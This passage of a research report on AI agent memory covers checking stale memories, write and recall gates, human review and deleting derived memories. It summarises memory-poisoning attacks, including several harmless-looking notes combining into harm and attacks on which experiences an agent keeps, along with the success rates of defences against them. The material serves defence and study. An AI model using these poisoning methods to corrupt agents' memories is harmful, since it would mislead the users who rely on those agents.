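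High stakes are therefore the best reason to check. The other common triggers matter mainly because they raise p. A weak source raises p from the start, and the best remedy is a second, authoritative source, such as the staff directory in Kwon's test. Conflict with new information is another good trigger. In *AMA* (2026), a model compares recalled memories and starts a refresh when they contradict each other. But this comparison can't detect a change that never reached the agent, like the reassigned phone number.

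A memory's age is a rougher guide to whether it needs checking, since a job that the user called temporary is worth checking after eight months, while a date of birth is not. In a test with repeated changes to the data, a version of Ren and Zhang's system was 19 percentage points more accurate than rules that discarded memories after a fixed time, at 40 to 48 percent lower cost.

Without guidance, agents are poor at choosing which memories to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave six models a business scenario with six memories and let them look up the sources of two. One memory banned a discount, but a newer record had lifted the ban. The models looked up the ban's source in only about one run in five. When the ban was out of date, 77 percent of their decisions still followed it. Using one of the two lookups on the ban raised the number of decisions consistent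 with the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150.

Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made little difference. Telling the models in one sentence to prefer checking memories that limit a possible action worked about as well as choosing the right source for the models. But that rule suited the scenario, which was built around an outdated ban. It would not lead an agent to check a memory such as "Version X is safe", which permits an action. A broader rule would be to check whatever the planned action depends on.

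### The cost of checking everything

Wang and colleagues also compared checking policies on 200 runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, where half the runs involved outdated memories.

| Policy | Tasks completed (%) | Runs with harm (%) | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 35.5 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Check everything | 11.0 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| Check according to the stakes | 28.0 | 10.0 | 2.1 |

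An agent that checked everything prevented slightly more harm than one that checked selectively, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks and carried out only 55 percent of the safe actions it had proposed. A simpler policy completed 30.5 percent of tasks with a 10.5 percent harm rate but used more resources on checking, so the selective policy was not clearly the best.

A check can also be too broad. In one of Ren and Zhang's simulations, a check that covered more data than the answer depended on rejected 41.3 percent of memories that were still valid, while a narrower check rejected 2.7 percent. The agent could solve those tasks again, so the broad check slowed it down but didn't make it less accurate. When a question depended on very many facts, checking every fact took as much work as starting over.

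The damage is worse if the agent overwrites a memory whenever a check fails. Suppose 950 of its 1,000 memories are true and a check gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time. Checking them all would catch 45 of the 50 false memories but wrongly reject 95 true ones. Li and colleagues found that when corrections were missing or unreliable, FPA lowered accuracy from 37.8 to 21.2 percent, because it withheld old records without sound replacements. Those records were still in storage, though, so a better check could have restored them.

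## What would a complete write policy look like, and what would it cost?

A complete write policy would record events readily, store claims as facts only on good evidence, and require a fresh check before the agent acts on a claim that could do harm. It would also let someone withdraw a claim along with everything the agent had derived from it. Researchers have tested most of these parts separately, but none of them has tested the whole combination, which is this report's synthesis. Their results suggest that the main drawbacks would be the time it takes people and the true memories the agent fails to use. The extra computing needed is often small.

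### Two statements from the same week

A policy that treated the 3 March forum post and the user's remark about the server the same way would probably mishandle one of them.

| Step | The forum post | The user's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Keep the post with its author, address and time | Keep the user's exact words and the date |
| Write the note | "A forum user recommended version X. Nobody has checked its security." | "The user says the server cannot run anything newer than version W." |
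| Set its status | Candidate, which the agent can find only by searching | Usable at once, as the user's statement |
| Seek support | Check a list of known flaws and the release notes, and ignore copies of the post | Read the server's configuration, if possible |
| Decide | Promote, reject, or leave for a person | Promote once the configuration confirms it |
| Before installing | Look up version X again, and block the installation if only the post supports it | Compare the chosen version with the limit |
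| If it proves wrong | Withdraw the claim and whatever the agent derived from it | Replace it with the user's correction |

*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes a system that makes a similar distinction when it retrieves memories. It keeps uncertain memories if they record the user's constraints or current preferences, but excludes them if they record beliefs or unverified facts. That seems right here, because wrongly relying on the post may give the user an insecure version, which is worse than the older version they would get if the agent wrongly followed the server limit.

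### What two imperfect checks add up to

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 candidate memories, of which 50 are false. A gate admits 90 percent of the true ones and 60 percent of the false ones, leaving 855 true and 30 false. It has rejected 95 true memories to keep out 20 false ones, and the false share has fallen only from 5 to 3.4 percent.

A check at recall that would catch half of all false memories on its own leaves 15 in use if its errors are independent of the gate's. Up to 30 stay in use if it tends to miss the same ones as the gate, because the only false memories that reach it are those the gate missed. Having the same model read the same note twice risks this overlap. Looking up version X in a list of security flaws is safer because the list is different evidence.

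The recall check will also hold back some true memories. Suppose it holds back 10 percent of them, or about 86, and the agent needs each memory once. The table counts a missing true memory as one unit of harm and compares two assumptions about how much harm a false one does.

| Policy | False memories in use | True memories missing | Total harm if a false memory costs 1 | Total harm if it costs 9 |
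|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 50 | 0 | 50 | 450 |
| Gate only | 30 | 95 | 125 | 365 |
| Gate and independent recall check | 15 | 181 | 196 | 316 |
| Gate and recall check with the same blind spots | 30 | 181 | 211 | 451 |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, every check makes matters worse. If a false memory is nine times as bad as the other mistake, two independent checks reduce the harm by about 30 percent, but a recall check that misses the same false memories as the gate cancels the gate's benefit. These numbers are invented, but they are a good reason to save the recall check for risky actions, where a false memory does the most harm.

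### Usefulness and risk at each stage

*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (Zang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of tradeoff with a framework called MemGauge, which varies one stage of an agent's memory (writing, managing or retrieving) while holding the other two fixed.

Zang and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, on 200 questions about long conversations. In the clean condition, an earlier session had given the agent the information it needed, and they measured how often it answered correctly. In the poisoned condition, another session had also pushed the agent towards a particular wrong answer, and they measured how often this attack succeeded.

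The model ranked the passages in each session by usefulness, and the experiment varied what share of them the agent stored. When the agent stored 30 to 50 percent, it answered about 20 to 42 percent of the clean questions correctly, and attacks generally succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. When it stored everything, it answered more questions correctly, but attacks succeeded 37 to 64 percent of the time.

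So selecting for usefulness helped, even though it doesn't test whether a memory is true. The models seem to have ranked the harmful parts of the poisoned sessions low. In a test with one model, attacks succeeded 27 percent of the time when the agent stored the first half of each session, and 2 to 8 percent of the time when it stored the half that a model ranked as most useful. I would not count on this protection against ordinary bad advice, because a plain recommendation of version X might rank much higher than the text in these attacks.

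For management, they compared rules for handling records already in storage. Quarantining records from untrusted sources almost stopped attacks that arrived through tools and barely affected clean answers. It would have held back the forum post too, provided the post still had its label. But it did much less against attacks that arrived through user messages, lowering their success rate only from 52 to 37 percent in one test with 500 background memories. A stricter rule, which kept only records consistent with confirmed outcomes, worked better against both kinds of attack, but it relied on users and tools always supplying complete and reliable confirmation.

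Correct answers and successful attacks both increased when systems retrieved relevant memories more often. In the controlled test, this largely followed from the design, which gave helpful and harmful records the same chance of appearing. The results from four existing memory systems are more convincing. When each system returned seven memories instead of one, correct answers rose from 25–29 percent to 53–64 percent, and successful attacks rose from 5–12 percent to 36–54 percent.

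Zang and colleagues also switched each system's own management of stored records off and on.

| System | Share of text kept (%) | Correct when clean, off (%) | Correct when clean, on (%) | Attack succeeds, off (%) | Attack succeeds, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 36.5 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 32.6 | 17.6 |
| A-MEM | 55.7 | 48.3 | 46.0 | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| Hindsight | 69.4 | 56.3 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 29.3 |
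| LangMem | 74.5 | 52.8 | 52.3 | 47.3 | 22.5 |

Memory management reduced successful attacks by 11 to 25 points and lowered accuracy by at most four points, a much better tradeoff than retrieving fewer memories. Mem0 kept the least text and was the hardest to mislead, yet it answered about as many clean questions as LangMem. The comparison can't show that keeping less text made Mem0 harder to mislead, because the four systems differ in many other ways. Mem0 also tends to lose information, which badly hurt its performance in the MemProbe test.

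### Harmless notes that do harm together

Suppose one note records that version X runs on a test machine, and another records that the company's server should match the test machine. Neither note is false or suspicious, but together they could lead the agent to install version X on a server that cannot run it. A gate that examines one note at a time would let both through.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can exploit this gap. In tests with ten models, a consistency check at the time of writing stopped most attacks that relied on a single harmful note, and about 5 percent of those tests ended in harm. The figure was more than a fifth when the harm came from several notes that each looked innocent, and more than a quarter for notes that mattered only in a particular later situation.

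Adding a filter for unusual notes and a retrieval method that favours reliable sources reduced the overall rate to about 11 percent, compared with 63 percent without any defence. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than a point.

These results allow a rough test of whether the three layers fail independently. If they do, the fraction of attacks that get past all three should equal the product of the fractions that get past each one. For single harmful notes, the product is about 4 percent, which matches the result. For harm spread over several notes, it is about 3 percent, but about 12 percent of attacks got through. One possible reason is that removing any one note can break such an attack, so the layers may often have stopped the same easy cases. The calculation assumes that each layer had the same settings alone and in combination.

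An agent can also be misled by a memory that contains only true notes, for example if it saved every successful installation of version X and none of the failures. *MemForm* (2026) reports on attacks that manipulate which experiences an agent keeps. In tests with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attacks succeeded 68.9 percent of the time without a defence, and none of five defences brought the rate below 60 percent.

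### Checking memories at retrieval

A check at retrieval can use the user's question and the other memories that the agent is about to use, neither of which is available when a memory is written. *A-MemGuard* describes a check that compares the conclusions that related memories lead to and flags a memory that conflicts with the rest. It reports that this reduced successful attacks by more than 95 percent. In *MemForm*, an adapted version lowered the average success rate by only 8.2 percentage points, though that was the best result of the five defences. Comparing memories can't help much if the related ones contain the same mistake.

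*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) checks the origins of memories instead of their content. It flags a set of retrieved memories if several have the same writer, date from about the same time and come from the same context. If the pattern is unclear, a language model checks each memory. MemShield detected 99 percent of coordinated attacks, compared with 38 percent for the language model alone, and wrongly flagged 9.6 percent of harmless sets. The origin check alone also detected 99 percent, so the language model added little to detection.

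MemShield is not designed to catch a lone false note, such as one based on a single forum post. It may also suit a shared database better than a personal agent, because an agent often writes several legitimate notes within a few minutes in one session, and these could look like a coordinated attack.

Other designs use a language model to assess every retrieved memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the model checks whether the memory is relevant and safe, and keeps an instruction only if it came from a trusted source.

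In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the harm such a filter does when nobody is attacking. The filter judged each memory without access to the user's question or the original message. It rejected only 2.2 percent of them, but 14.9 percent of questions lost at least one memory. In a sample of 50 rejections, only two were justified. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, and three of those turned a right answer into a wrong one.

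The filter had no detectable effect on overall accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of two or three points. Running it used 3 percent more tokens, the units of text that models process, and running it with three other defences used 4.5 percent more. Bhowmik suggests showing the filter the question and the original message. This would use more tokens, and nobody has tested whether it helps.

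Some protections need no model at all. Louck found that a rule based on the original channel of a memory added no perceptible delay.

### Who should review uncertain candidates?

GovMem sent 69 percent of its candidates to a person for review. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would require 690 reviews, or 23 hours of work if each took two minutes. Qi and colleagues still explicitly include human review in their policy, because automatic promotion proved unreliable on records from other agents.

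An agent can reduce the work by postponing each review until the claim matters. Nobody needs to decide whether version X is safe until someone wants to install it, and many candidates will never affect an action. But the agent then interrupts the user in the middle of a task, when the user has the strongest reason to click "yes" and carry on.

The reviewer also has to know the subject, and most users can't judge whether a library is secure. If the agent asks "Is version X safe?" and records the answer as confirmation, it gives a stranger's claim the user's authority without any new evidence. The agent should instead show the reviewer where the claim came from and what the agent has checked, and send security questions to someone responsible for security.

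Full review makes more sense for a small set of lasting rules. Lin and colleagues describe VerificAgent, in which people audit candidate memories before the system freezes them into a set of safety rules. An organisation could realistically do this for the few instructions that all its agents follow.

Users also need to be able to find mistakes that nobody sent them for review. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *Agent memory* recommends keeping approved instructions, lasting information and temporary working notes separate, so that people can see what the agent is carrying forward. Showing each claim's source, status and last check beside it would also help. A user has little reason to question "Version X is safe" on its own, but has more reason to if it is labelled "forum user, 3 March, unchecked".

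### Removing a claim and its copies

Suppose someone discloses a security flaw in version X on 10 March. By then the agent has mentioned version X in a weekly summary, written it into a set-up procedure and installed it on a test machine. Correcting one line in MEMORY.md would not change the summary, the procedure or the test machine.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in conversations and then deleted them. When they deleted only the original text, they could still recover about 20 percent of the codes from summaries, about as many as when they left the original in place. When they also rewrote, deleted or redacted the summaries, they could recover none. But these were exact codes, and a paraphrase such as "the forum's preferred version" would be harder to find.

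The simplest remedy is to restore a copy of the whole memory from before 3 March. That would remove the claim about version X, but also the user's remark about the server. It could also bring back things the user has since deleted, so Lin and colleagues require that later deletions and changes in access still apply to a restored memory.

A more selective method follows the links from a source to everything the agent derived from it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems that do not follow these links. After a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool, these systems left 70 to 94 percent of the affected items in use. The paper's own method, MemoRepair, withdraws every affected item and then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid. It left no affected items in use, as its design ensures when the links are complete. But it restored only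 5 to 45 percent of the items it might have rebuilt, and trying every possible repair restored only slightly more.

Withdrawing everything is excessive if a claim has other support. *Stashbird* (2026) describes a system that keeps a stored relationship if another conversation supports it, and hides affected summaries until it has rewritten them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, also preserve claims with independent support, and save computation by rerunning only the steps that affect the agent's final answer. In 150 test cases where they already knew which memory was faulty, this corrected the answer 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent when a language model directed the repair. However, the narrower repair can leave part of the problem behind. When the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6 percent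 of cases, compared with 12.1 percent for the model-directed repair.

All these methods depend on records of where each memory came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a summary that loses this information also loses the trail a later deletion would have to follow. Even a system's delete command can leave a copy. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane found in *Forget the Lineage* (2026) that one version of Mem0 wrote the old text of a deleted memory into its history.

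LinEra encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of all its sources. Destroying one source's key therefore makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups. In its developers' largest test, an attacker with all the files and current keys could recover 67 of 71 deleted secrets when the software had erased only the original messages, but none when it used LinEra.

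The price is the loss of memories that the agent wrote with the deleted message in view, even if they used nothing from it. If the agent had f messages in view, directly or through earlier summaries, when it wrote a memory, and the user deletes a random fraction p of all messages, the memory survives with probability

(1 − p)^f

With 1 percent of messages deleted, a note based on four messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving, and a summary of 100 messages has a 37 percent chance. This is why LinEra lost so many more memories when the agent summarised whole sessions. Ameur and colleagues repaired most of the damage by writing new summaries from the surviving messages, which required another model call for each affected session. The agent's score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and returned to 27.9 after the rewriting.

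A user who wants private information erased needs this kind of deletion, but a false claim usually needs a milder correction. The agent should stop treating "Version X is safe" as a fact and withdraw the set-up procedure, but keep the record that it installed version X on the test machine. That record is still true, and someone will need it to find the machine and replace the library, because changing the agent's memory doesn't undo the installation.
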